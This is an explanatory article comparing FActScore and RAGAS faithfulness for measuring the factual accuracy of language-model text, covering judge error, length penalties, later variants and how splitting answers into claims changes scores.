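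The paper's abstract reports an error rate below 2% for the estimator, meaning the gap between its score and the human one. That is true only if you pick the best variant for each model being tested. Inst-LLAMA with the nonparametric check is off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT with passages is off by 0.8 for PerplexityAI, but by 5.1 for InstructGPT and 6.8 for ChatGPT. No variant stays within 2 points for all three models, and someone testing a new model can't tell which variant to trust without human labels.

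Min and colleagues recommend running both variants and reporting their correlation, which was 0.99 across the 12 models and the human-written biographies. This is good evidence about the order of the models, but not about the level of the scores. GPT-4 scored 73.1 with ChatGPT as judge and 59.9 with the other variant. The variants also disagreed about whether GPT-4 or ChatGPT scored higher, although the gap was small both times.

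There is less evidence outside biographies. In a small trial, Min and colleagues had ChatGPT summarise ten research papers on language processing and checked the summaries against a collection of such papers. The estimate was 73.6 and the human score was 66.2.

### Right on average, wrong on the claims

A judge that guesses at random can still have a low error rate. It would give every system a score of about 50%, which is 7.5 points from InstructGPT's human score and 8.3 from ChatGPT's. Inst-LLAMA with passages was further off for both systems.

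The reason is that opposite mistakes cancel out. Take ten claims, six supported and four not, so that the correct score is 0.6, and two imaginary judges:

| Judge | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Score | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 4 |

Judge B gets the score exactly right despite four wrong verdicts out of ten, while judge A makes only one mistake and is 10 points off. To capture this difference, Min and colleagues also calculated F1, which combines the share of rejected claims that are really unsupported with the share of unsupported claims that the judge rejects. F1 is high only if both shares are high. Judge A rejects three claims, all correctly, and misses one, so its F1 is 2 × (1 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.75), or about 0.86. For judge B, both shares are one half, so its F1 is 0.5.

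The real data included a judge much like judge B. Inst-LLAMA with passages estimated PerplexityAI's score to within 0.1 points, the smallest error in the test, but its F1 on the same claims was only 0.51. ChatGPT with passages had the highest F1 for all three systems (0.88, 0.80 and 0.66), yet its score estimates were further off than those of Inst-LLAMA with the nonparametric check for two of the three systems. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting claims it should have rejected, so they did not cancel out.

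Whether mistakes cancel also depends on how accurate the text is. If s is the true share of supported claims, a is the share of unsupported claims that the judge accepts, and b is the share of supported claims that it rejects, then

estimated score = s × (1 − b) + (1 − s) × a

Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.2. A text whose true score is 0.6 gets 0.6, but one whose true score is 0.8 gets 0.7, and one whose true score is 0.4 gets 0.5. The same judge therefore scores one model correctly, a better one too low and a worse one too high. This may partly explain why the best variant differed from system to system, though Min and colleagues also point to differences in how the systems wrote. These errors also tend to make automatic scores understate the differences between models. The human scores of InstructGPT and PerplexityAI were 29 points apart, but the scores from every variant in the table that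 used passages were only 15 to 26 points apart.

The estimator is therefore good enough for ranking models. But a developer who wants to highlight the false sentences in a text needs a high F1, which the error rate does not measure.

Min and colleagues also examined 30 claims that ChatGPT had misjudged with passages in front of it. In 70% of cases, the passages contained no direct evidence either way. Another 17% of the errors came from distracting passages, and 7% from claims that made no sense without the sentence around them. Only one of the 30 errors was a misreading of the right passage. Trying three different retrievers made almost no difference to the results. Many of the hard claims were false, but no passage directly contradicted them. For example, if a biography credits an actress with a film she never made, no passage will say that she wasn't in it, so the judge has to read the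 whole page to notice that the film is missing.

### The length penalty

A model that writes one safe sentence per person could get a very high FActScore. The package therefore includes a length penalty that the definition in the paper lacks. According to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, a software-security service, the developers modelled it on BLEU, an older score for machine translation. In the code from Min, a text with n claims keeps its full score if n is at least 10. Otherwise the software multiplies the score by

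exp(1 − 10 ÷ n)

The multiplier is 0.78 for eight claims, 0.37 for five and 0.10 for three. A biography with five claims, all correct, therefore scores 0.37, while one with 20 claims, half of them wrong, scores 0.50. The penalty hardly affects the long biographies in the original study, but it can dominate the scores of short answers.

The penalty is on by default, and users can turn it off by setting the `gamma` parameter to 0. The package returns the score both with and without the penalty. A published FActScore for short texts means little unless the authors report which one they used.

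Unlike the paper, the package also counts refusals by default, and the user has to turn on detection to exclude them. If InstructGPT extracts a single claim from an apology, the multiplier is about 0.0001, so the refusal counts as almost zero in the average. The package's general-purpose detector is crude. It checks whether a text begins with "I'm sorry" or contains "provide more", so it would miss a plain "I don't know". Min and colleagues advise users to write a detector for their own model.

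### OpenFActScore and other later versions

The original estimator no longer runs as published because in January 2024 OpenAI retired text-davinci-003, the version of InstructGPT that split sentences into facts. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rewrote the software so that any model from the Hugging Face library can split the sentences or check the facts. They tested four open models on the 2023 human labels.

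To compare models at splitting text into claims, Lage and Ostermann measured how close each model's claims were in meaning to the human-corrected ones. Gemma (0.867) and Olmo (0.864) scored almost the same, followed by Llama 3.1 (0.813). Qwen came last (0.619) because it tended to include its reasoning in the output. For verification, they added up the gaps between each model's scores and the human scores for three systems. The totals were 12.2 points for Gemma, 13.4 for Llama, 27.8 for Qwen and 55.6 for Olmo. Olmo was far too lenient as a judge, giving ChatGPT 78.4 when the human score was 58.3. Lage and Ostermann chose Gemma for verification and Olmo for splitting, since Olmo's training data is also public.

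They then scored ten of the models from the 2023 paper. The results correlated at above 0.99 with both of the original variants, and the order of the ten was the same as with ChatGPT as judge. The scores themselves were much lower:

| Model | Original, ChatGPT as judge | Original, Inst-LLAMA with nonparametric check | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
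| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

Most of the new scores are about two thirds of those with ChatGPT as judge, but the correlation is almost perfect because it shows only that scores rise and fall together. Lage and Ostermann do not explain the drop. Gemma's strictness is an unlikely cause, because it had scored ChatGPT slightly too high, at 60.0, on the human-corrected claims. The claims that Olmo produces are a more likely cause. Whatever the cause, a score from OpenFActScore is not comparable with one from the 2023 paper.

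Other researchers have kept the method but replaced its components. *It's All Training* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 both to split answers into claims and to check those claims against Wikipedia, for 500 subjects. The paper calculated its margins of error by resampling whole subjects instead of single claims. This is the right choice because claims about one person tend to be right or wrong together. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get 30 claims wrong through one mistake, and counting these as 30 independent observations would make the score look far more certain than it is.

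*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) uses search and links to find evidence beyond the subject's own page. To test the method in Chinese, its researchers translated the claims and Wikipedia pages from the 2023 data and ran their version of FActScore on them. The scores were on average 7.8% lower than the human judgements, so the accuracy measured on English biographies does not necessarily carry over to another language.

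## What do the two scores say about the same answer?

Suppose a user asks a RAG system who designed the fictional Harlow Bridge and when it opened. The retriever finds a passage stating that Ada Venn designed the bridge and that it opened in 1931. The evaluator's trusted source also names Ada Venn, but gives 1932 as the opening year and adds that the bridge is 410 metres long. The system answers, "Ada Venn designed the Harlow Bridge, which opened in 1931 and is 410 metres long."

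| Claim | Retrieved passage | Trusted source | RAGAS verdict | FActScore verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Venn designed the bridge. | Ada Venn | Ada Venn | Supported | Supported |
| The bridge opened in 1931. | 1931 | 1932 | Supported | Not supported |
| The bridge is 410 metres long. | No length given | 410 metres | Not supported | Supported |

Both scores are 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, but the two methods give the same verdict on only one of the three claims. A developer who saw only the totals might wrongly think that the methods agreed. The FActScore figure follows the paper's definition. The software's default length penalty would cut it to 0.06 because the answer has only three claims.

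The two failures need different fixes. The length fails under RAGAS because the model added it and the passage does not contain it. The developer can tell the model to use only the passage, or supply a passage that includes the length. The date fails under FActScore because the passage is wrong and the model copied it correctly. Stricter instructions would not help, so the developer has to correct the document or get the retriever to find a better one.

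This is what would happen to the scores after various changes:

| Change | New answer | RAGAS | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses only the original passage | Venn, 1931 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| The developer corrects the passage's date but adds no length | Venn, 1932, 410 metres | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 |
| The retriever finds the trusted source, and the model follows it | Venn, 1932, 410 metres | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 |
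| The retriever finds the trusted source, but the model repeats the old date | Venn, 1931, 410 metres | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |

In the first row, the model drops a true claim and keeps a false one, so the answer becomes perfectly faithful but its FActScore falls. In the last row, the retriever works, but both totals are the same as at the start. The claim that fails under RAGAS is now the date instead of the length, so the developer can tell that the remaining fault lies with the model.

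When a claim fails FActScore, the error may have come from the retrieved passage or from the model. Comparing the RAGAS and FActScore verdicts on each claim helps identify the source. If only the passage supports a claim, the developer should suspect the passage. If only the trusted source supports it, the model has probably added something true from memory. If neither does, the model may have made it up, or the trusted source may not cover it. This depends on the trusted source being right. If the Harlow Bridge really opened in 1931, the same verdicts would lead the developer to replace a correct passage.

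### The two methods side by side

| | RAGAS faithfulness | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The answer's claims against the context | The text's claims against a knowledge source |
| Who chooses the source | The system's retriever, from the developer's collection | The evaluator |
| Does checking need its own retrieval? | No, the judge reads the context | Yes, the software searches for passages for each claim |
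| Abstentions | The paper gives no rule, and an answer with no claims gives 0 ÷ 0 | The definition leaves them out, but the software counts them unless the user turns on detection |
| Unit | One answer | One model, averaged over many prompts |
| Cost | Two calls to a judge model per answer | In 2023, about $4 per biography by hand or 8 cents by software |
| Intended text | Answers from a RAG system | Long texts full of specific facts, such as biographies |

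Es and colleagues don't give a price for RAGAS, but we can compare it roughly with FActScore by counting calls. FActScore's software makes one call for each sentence it splits and another for each claim it checks. A typical ChatGPT biography from 2023 has about eight sentences and 35 claims, so FActScore makes about 43 calls where RAGAS makes two. The difference in price is smaller than this suggests, because RAGAS sends the judge the whole context and the full list of claims at once.

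The choice between the two scores often depends on which texts the evaluator has. FActScore links a text to an outside knowledge base, which Es and colleagues object "is not always possible". For a company's internal records, there may be no better authority than the records themselves. But RAGAS needs the passages that the system retrieved, while FActScore needs only the finished text from the system, so an outsider can use FActScore on a commercial product that does not reveal those passages.

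The difference in unit affects how many answers an evaluator needs. RAGAS scores can be accurate for individual answers even if no one has shown that their averages rank systems correctly. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 122 versions of a RAG system, but two people scored only 50 answers for faithfulness, or 0.4 per version. The correlation between human and RAGAS scores was 0.83, but the paper acknowledges that 50 answers are too few to confirm the ranking.

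### What an outside source revealed about PerplexityAI

PerplexityAI, the search-based system in the 2023 biography study, could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. It scored 71.5%. To find out why, Min and colleagues took a random sample of 30 claims that the fact-checkers had marked as not supported and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A Wikipedia sentence contradicts a word or number in the claim | 10 | The biography made the baseball player Eric Hacker his league's Pitcher of the Year, but he was Pitcher of the Week |
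| A Wikipedia sentence contradicts the claim in a less direct way | 3 | The biography listed *Zero* among an actress's successful films, but it was a commercial failure |
| The page lacks something it would mention if true | 7 | The biography credited Julia Faye with a role in *Cleopatra* |
| The claim is subjective | 5 | The biography repeated a journalist's praise of Chadwick Boseman as if it were fact |
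| The claim is irrelevant | 1 | The biography remarked that little information exists about Zamfir Arbore |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent | 1 | Wikipedia listed one award for a director's debut in a table and several in the text |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 | The supporting sentence was on another person's or organisation's page |

In 13 of the 30 cases, a single sentence on Wikipedia refuted the claim. A system that had retrieved the right page should not make such errors, but we can't tell from the sample whether the search or the writing was at fault. In one case, a biography said the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023, which was still in the future when the system wrote the biography. Wikipedia gives November 2020. The wrong date is unlikely to have come from a web page, so a faithfulness check would probably have caught it too.

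A faithfulness check would probably not have flagged the praise of Boseman. Wikipedia quotes the journalist by name, and PerplexityAI copied the words without the attribution, so a judge that looked for the claim in the retrieved text would find it.

Irrelevant material, which made up 14.8% of PerplexityAI's output, is a bigger blind spot. Irrelevant claims from InstructGPT and ChatGPT nearly always followed from an earlier wrong claim, but many of PerplexityAI's came straight from its search results. Such claims are faithful to those results, so RAGAS could penalise them only through its separate answer relevance score. FActScore's automatic version has no "irrelevant" verdict either, but it would still reject many of these claims because it looks for evidence only on the subject's own Wikipedia page.

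Sentences with citations in PerplexityAI's answers were no more likely to be accurate than those without. PerplexityAI cited sources for 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those that it did not. These figures count only whether a citation was present, not whether the cited page supported the sentence. Testing that would require checking each sentence against its cited page, which is much closer to what RAGAS does.

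This was a product from early 2023. OpenAI later found far fewer errors in models that could browse the web, but it did not measure whether citations had become a better sign of accuracy.

### Studies that apply both approaches

Few researchers have applied both kinds of score to the same texts, and those who have usually adapted at least one of them. Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison in *Listen to the Context*. They gave several models 334 open-ended tasks about climate change, with passages from a collection of 756 documents that included reports by the UN's climate panel. GPT-4o split each answer into claims using RAGAS's method. It checked each claim first against the passages the model had received, then against passages found by searching the whole collection for that claim. The first check follows RAGAS and the second resembles FActScore, so the two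 scores differ only in the evidence used.

| System | Supported by the retrieved passages (%) | Supported by the collection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 72 |
| ClimateGPT 7B Faithful+ | 57 | 69 |
| Llama 2 70B | 54 | 68 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48 | 65 |
| ClimateGPT 70B | 30 | 62 |
| ClimateGPT 7B | 30 | 61 |
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 33 | 68 |

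Apart from one tie in each column, the eight systems that used retrieval rank in the same order on both scores. But the faithfulness scores span 42 points and the factuality scores only 13, because the models' claims about climate change were already mostly accurate without any passages, with factuality scores between 57% and 68%.

ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, hardly used the passages it was given, a problem that was clear from its faithfulness score but barely visible in its factuality score. When the 7B version answered without seeing the passages, they supported 25% of its claims by coincidence. When it could read them, they supported only 30%. Thulke and colleagues traced the problem to training examples whose answers went well beyond the passages supplied with them. Removing those examples produced the Faithful+ version, which scored 27 points higher on faithfulness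 but only 8 points higher on factuality.

The two scores also rank systems differently when the table includes one that does not retrieve. GPT-4o answering from memory scored higher on factuality than Llama 2 7B with retrieval (68% to 65%), but much lower on faithfulness (33% to 48%). A developer choosing between a strong model without retrieval and a weak one with it would make opposite choices depending on which score they used.

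Another reason to be cautious about the matching order is that the retrieved passages came from the same collection used to judge whether claims were true, so a faithful claim would normally pass both checks. If the Harlow Bridge passage had been in the collection, the wrong date could have passed both checks. This design can detect true claims that an answer adds to the retrieved passages, but it is poorly suited to detecting errors in the passages themselves. Thulke and colleagues also regard their factuality figures as lower bounds, because they found true claims that failed when the search missed the evidence or the collection lacked it.

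The gap between faithfulness and truth can be much wider. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) labelled claims from four small open models for both properties. A version of GPT-4o with web search assigned the labels, and people rechecked the claims it marked as false or unverifiable. For Llama 3B, 37.3% of claims were faithful and 91.0% were true, so more than half were true but unfaithful. The models also ranked differently on the two properties. Gemma 4B had the highest share of faithful claims (44.7%) and the lowest share of true ones (88.8%), although all four models' shares of true claims were within three percentage points of each other.

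A gap like this was almost inevitable because the instructions told the models to draw equally on the passages and on their own knowledge. The figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary RAG answers contain true claims that aren't in the passages, but they do show that a text can score low on faithfulness even when nearly all of it is true.

Fadeeva and colleagues also tested whether a faithfulness score could identify the false claims, using AlignScore, a small model that estimates how well a passage supports a claim. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, AlignScore scored between 0.06 and 0.23 for the four models. In a separate test with short answers from Llama 3B, its score fell from 0.21 to −0.03 when half of the passages contained planted errors.

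Thulke and colleagues want every fact to come from the passages, while Fadeeva and colleagues care more about catching false claims. The Llama 3B figures support Fadeeva and colleagues' priority for questions about public knowledge. A reviewer who flagged every unfaithful claim would flag 63% of the model's output, although only 6% of the output was false.

Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct comparison in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, but they used articles based on videos and did not run FActScore itself. One of their own scores, InfoP, is similar to FActScore when it checks each claim against every video relevant to the topic. They also adapted RAGAS faithfulness so that the same judge model checked the same claims, but only against the videos the system had used. Human annotators then judged the claims with all the relevant videos available.

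Martin and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. InfoP's agreement with the annotators was 0.73, and RAGAS's was 0.03.

The test that made RAGAS look so bad favoured InfoP, because the annotators had the same evidence as InfoP and more than RAGAS. It was also small, with ten topics and three articles per topic. The system wrote one of the three without any videos, so that article had no context in the usual sense. InfoP's agreement with the annotators also depended heavily on the judge model, and dropped to 0.20 with a different one. When people rated the overall quality of the articles instead, InfoP and RAGAS agreed with them about equally poorly, at 0.21 and 0.18. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of source can change a ranking, but weak evidence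 that either score is better. Martin and colleagues do not report how closely the two scores' rankings matched each other.

Some disagreement is normal even between scores that use the same kind of evidence. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) applied FActScore and three similar methods, all of which checked claims against outside knowledge, to summaries by people and by five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All four methods scored the human summaries higher on average, by 0.04 to 0.13, but no model came first on all four. So a clear difference between two groups can hold across methods even if the ranking of similar models changes. Even the difference between groups can change when the evidence does. When Liu and colleagues checked the summaries only against their source documents, the human ones scored below the models' average on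 one of the five datasets.

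## How does the way an answer is split into claims change the score?

Consider again the sentence "Ada Venn designed the Harlow Bridge, which opened in 1931 and is 410 metres long." The trusted source confirms the designer and the length but gives 1932 as the opening year. Two facts are right and one is wrong, so the FActScore is 2 ÷ 3. Now suppose the splitter, the model that turns the text into claims, also lists "The Harlow Bridge is a bridge" and "Ada Venn is a designer". The source supports both, so the score rises to 4 ÷ 5, although the text has not changed. A coarser split lowers the score:

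| Claims from the splitter | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence as one claim | 0 ÷ 1 = 0 |
| Designer and year together; length | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| Designer; year; length | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Designer; year; length; two trivial truths | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 |

The same arithmetic applies to RAGAS faithfulness, because both scores divide by the number of claims and neither formula defines what counts as one claim.

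The effect can be large in real text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies and graded each biography against Wikipedia twice, once by claim and once by sentence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences. For GPT-4o, the figures were 79% and 53%. Part of the gap arises because the researchers excluded subjective claims from the claim count but kept every sentence in the sentence count.

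Weighting the claims can limit the effect of trivial ones. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) evaluates answers to veterinary questions and rates each claim from 1 to 5 for the harm it could do if it were wrong. It raises the rating to the power 2.426, so a claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as a claim rated 1. If an answer made three claims rated 5, one of them unsupported, adding two supported claims rated 1 would raise its score only from 0.667 to 0.671. But the weights depend on judging harm, which people find hard. The veterinary annotators agreed less about harm (0.47, where 1 is full agreement) than about whether the source supported a claim (0.62).

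### What a good split needs

A good split meets four requirements:

- Every claim follows from the text.
- The claims together cover everything the text asserts.
- Each claim is small, so that a verdict applies to one piece of information.
- Each claim makes sense alone, because the judge may check it without the sentence around it.

The first three requirements come from Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, who illustrate them with a partly false sentence that calls Charles Babbage "a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". The claim that Babbage was an engineer breaks the first requirement, because the sentence does not mention engineering. A list containing only "mathematician" breaks the second, and would give the sentence a perfect score by leaving out its mistakes. "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic" breaks the third, because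 it puts a true statement and a false one under a single verdict.

The last two requirements conflict. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The smallest claim is "France has a population of 64.5 million", which a judge could reject after reading a source that includes the overseas departments or one from another year. If the splitter keeps both conditions, the claim makes sense alone, but it then contains three pieces of information, and a wrong year makes the whole claim fail.

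Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, turned the first two requirements into automatic scores and added one for repetition. Completeness is the estimated probability that the claims, taken together, support the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that follow from the text. For repetition, a model groups claims when one follows from another, and the score is the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ P(C) × log P(C)

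where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Four separate claims score log 4, or about 1.39, and four paraphrases of one claim score 0. A splitter that returns the sentence unchanged does very well on the first two scores and gets 0 on the third. A high third score means little alone, however. In Huang's test, a small Llama model had by far the highest entropy (2.62), but only 11% of its claims followed from the text. None of the three scores measures whether a claim makes sense alone.

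### The same biographies, split six ways

Wanner and colleagues tested how much the splitter matters by changing it and holding everything else fixed. They took 6,000 biographies from the 2023 FActScore study, 500 from each of 12 models, and used the same judge throughout (Inst-LLAMA with passages and the nonparametric check). These were the main splitting methods:

- FActScore's own prompt, with its worked examples.
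- A reworded instruction with the same worked examples.
- A prompt from WiCE, a dataset for checking claims in Wikipedia.
- A prompt that included a grammatical analysis of the sentence.
- PredPatt, a program that extracts statements from the grammar of a sentence, with a language model to make them fluent.
- A new prompt with examples that the researchers had split by hand.

The new prompt is based on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's account of basic facts, so that each claim gives a property of one thing or a relation between two things.

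| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that follow from the text | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hand-split examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0 |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3 |
| Reworded instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9 |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8 |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0 |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1 |

The scores range from 24.1 to 35.3, but without PredPatt they are all within 2.3 points of each other. PredPatt produced claims such as "Rights are civil" and, from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees, "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

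The finest and coarsest splits both scored 33.0, although the finest produced more than twice as many claims. Splitting more finely raises a score only if it multiplies the true claims by more than the false ones, as it did with the trivial truths about the Harlow Bridge. The length penalty in the FActScore software probably also lowered the WiCE scores. WiCE's prompt split Alpaca 13B's biographies into about 11 claims on average, so many of them must have fallen below the penalty's threshold of 10, and the model's score was almost 6 points lower than with FActScore's own prompt. GPT-4's biographies, with 36 claims each, lost only 1 point.

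The order of the models was more stable than their scores. FActScore's prompt and the new one ranked all 12 models identically, although GPT-4 scored 55.9 with the first and 51.1 with the second. PredPatt, however, ranked ChatGPT above GPT-4. Switching to another reasonable splitter is therefore unlikely to reorder models whose scores are far apart, but it can easily account for a difference of a few points between two published scores.

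Wanner and colleagues argue that the most reliable FActScore comes from the best splitter. They rank splitters by how many claims per biography the original sentences support. Their own method ranked highest, with 42.3 against 31.7 for FActScore's prompt. Huang objects that a splitter could do well on this count by paraphrasing the same claim repeatedly. Wanner and colleagues also had no human verdicts on the new claims, so they showed that their splitter extracts more supported claims, but not that a score of 33.0 is closer to the truth than 35.3.

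In FActScore's own split of the sentence about Nash, many claims repeated an earlier claim and added a detail. If a splitter did this to the Harlow Bridge sentence, it might list "The bridge opened in 1931" and then "The bridge, which Ada Venn designed, opened in 1931". The wrong year would count twice, and the score would fall from 2 ÷ 3 to 2 ÷ 4.

Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support, so that the model under test does not lose points for errors introduced by the splitter. This filter raised the score in 80 of 84 comparisons. With FActScore's prompt, ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2 to 59.9, although the filter removed less than one claim per biography on average. Removing so few claims can hardly explain such a large increase. A more likely cause is that the data included refusals, and a refusal may drop out of the average if the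 filter removes all its claims.

The worked examples in a prompt seem to matter more than its instruction. The two prompts with the same examples gave almost the same number of claims and almost the same score. Someone who wants finer or coarser claims from RAGAS or FActScore should probably change the examples first.

### Claims that lose their context

Kartáč and colleagues give their splitter up to 2,000 characters of the preceding text so that it can replace words such as "he" with names and each claim keeps its subject. This solves the pronoun problem, but a claim about France's population must also include the date of the figure and what the figure excludes.

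VeriScore, the method by Song and colleagues, extracts only checkable claims and keeps such conditions inside the claim. This changes the score in two ways. First, opinions and advice are left out of the denominator. An answer with six supported claims, two unsupported claims and two opinions scores 0.6 if the opinions count as unsupported and 0.75 if the splitter skips them. Second, a claim with several conditions passes or fails as a unit. If the text is "France is located in Europe" followed by the sentence about its population, and only the year is wrong, VeriScore extracts two claims and one fails, so the score is 0.5.

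TriQua is designed to keep the conditions without this penalty. It represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches conditions such as the year as separate qualifiers. The judge reads the fact with its qualifiers and marks the parts that are wrong. Each core fact and each qualifier counts as one unit. The text about France has four units (France's location, its population, the year and the exclusion), so if only the year is wrong, the score is 0.75.

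TriQua also counts a repeated unit only once. If a sentence says that the footballer Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians, TriQua may attach the club to each trophy. Counting the club twice would give four units for three pieces of information.

The measured gains are small. Liu and colleagues compared the methods' scores with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, using five judge models. TriQua's scores were off by 7.9 to 8.5 points on average, and VeriScore's by 8.7 to 9.0. RefChecker, which uses the same three-part facts without qualifiers, was off by 8.5 to 10.1 points, but with three of the five judges it ranked the biographies slightly better than TriQua did.

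The comparison also favours methods that count small units, because the human scores are based on the small claims from 2023. When the researchers scored each TriQua fact and its qualifiers as a single unit, the error rose to between 9.2 and 10.1 points, worse than VeriScore's. So the gain over VeriScore seems to come from how TriQua counts units, and the test provides little evidence about whether its claims preserve context better.

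### True claims about two people

A biography can be false even if every claim in it is true of someone with that name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked a Llama 2 model for a biography of Dick Hanley. It wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football coach of the same name. The biography had a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supported every claim, even though it combined two people into one.

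This happens because FActScore checks each claim separately and accepts evidence about either man. The original FActScore software searches only one subject's page, so it could catch the mistake if the evaluator chose beforehand which Hanley the text should describe. RAGAS faithfulness would probably miss it, because the model took its claims from retrieved passages that covered both men.

Chiang and Lee's remedy, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then checks each group against only the Wikipedia page that best matches it. Suppose a biography makes five true claims about the swimmer and three about the coach, and reads as if they were one man. Its FActScore is 8 ÷ 8, but its D-FActScore is 5 ÷ 8. If the text clearly separated the two men, the claims would form two groups and the D-FActScore would also be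 8 ÷ 8.

To test the method, the researchers collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. They gave each model five retrieved passages about a name and asked for a biography. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama beat Tulu on FActScore but lost to it on D-FActScore, so merging different people into one biography can reverse a ranking. Llama copied accurately from the passages, while Tulu was better at keeping people with the same name separate. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person it had read about. The models were from 2023 and the names were deliberately ambiguous, so the results can't be used to estimate how often current models merge people in ordinary use.

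The automatic version of D-FActScore, which used GPT-3.5 to group the claims, ranked the models in the same order as human evaluators did but understated the problem. Llama's D-FActScore was 9 points lower than its FActScore, compared with 16 points in the human evaluation. The method also needs a source that clearly separates people, as Wikipedia's pages do. On the open web, the evaluator would first have to work out which pages describe the same person.

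Grouping claims by person doesn't restore the other links between them. Chiang and Lee's example is the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, so a splitter that drops "because" turns a false sentence into two supported claims.

### Keeping the whole sentence

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these losses by leaving the sentence intact. A model lists the pairs of things the sentence connects, such as a person and a discovery. If the pairs form one short chain, the judge checks the sentence as a whole. If the chain is long or the pairs fall into unconnected groups, the judge checks each pair with the full sentence in view. If the evidence for a part is insufficient, the system writes a fuller claim about that part and searches again.

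Wang and colleagues compared ElementCheck with VeriScore and a faster method called FastFact, running all three with GPT-4o mini, on 2,468 sentences that all three had judged. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each label.

| Method | Supported or not | Supported, refuted or insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ElementCheck | 0.738 | 0.571 |
| VeriScore | 0.744 | 0.518 |
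| FastFact | 0.651 | 0.480 |

ElementCheck was better than VeriScore at separating refuted sentences from unverifiable ones, but no better at the two-way decision that RAGAS and FActScore make. It used fewer model calls, about 26 per answer compared with VeriScore's 45.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from keeping sentences whole. In a separate test, adding the second search raised ElementCheck's two-way balanced accuracy from 55% to 70%. Using the chains to pick complex sentences beat picking them at random by less than one point. ElementCheck gives one verdict per sentence, so it can't replace a score based on the share of supported claims. It would mark the whole Harlow Bridge sentence as refuted because of the year.

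### How accurate is splitting now?

Recent models rarely invent claims when they split a biography. In Liu and colleagues' tests of TriQua, VeriScore and RefChecker, a large open model from 2026 did the splitting, and two models checked whether the claims followed from the text. By either check, more than 99% of each method's claims did. In a biography with 35 claims, one bad claim moves the score by at most about 3 points, so these errors now have little effect on an average score.

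Harder texts still cause more trouble. On long answers about subjects such as business and virology, the two checkers gave these results:

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Claims that make sense alone |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 98.1–98.5% | 94.2–95.4% |
| VeriScore | 95.7–97.0% | 96.8–98.0% |
| RefChecker | 90.6–92.9% | 91.3–92.4% |

VeriScore's claims were the most likely to make sense on their own, but Liu and colleagues found that this was sometimes because it had added information that was not in the text. Providing context again conflicted with fidelity to the text, here at the level of a few percent.

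This evidence is limited because models did the checking, and they checked only the claims that the splitter had produced, so they could not detect omissions. Kartáč and colleagues cite earlier work on medical text in which VeriScore often left claims out and FActScore produced many redundant or incomplete ones. The evidence suggests that modern splitters seldom misstate a biography, but it is weaker on specialist subjects and on whether splitters capture every claim. Using better models also leaves open how large a claim should be.

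### Checking claims or judging the whole answer

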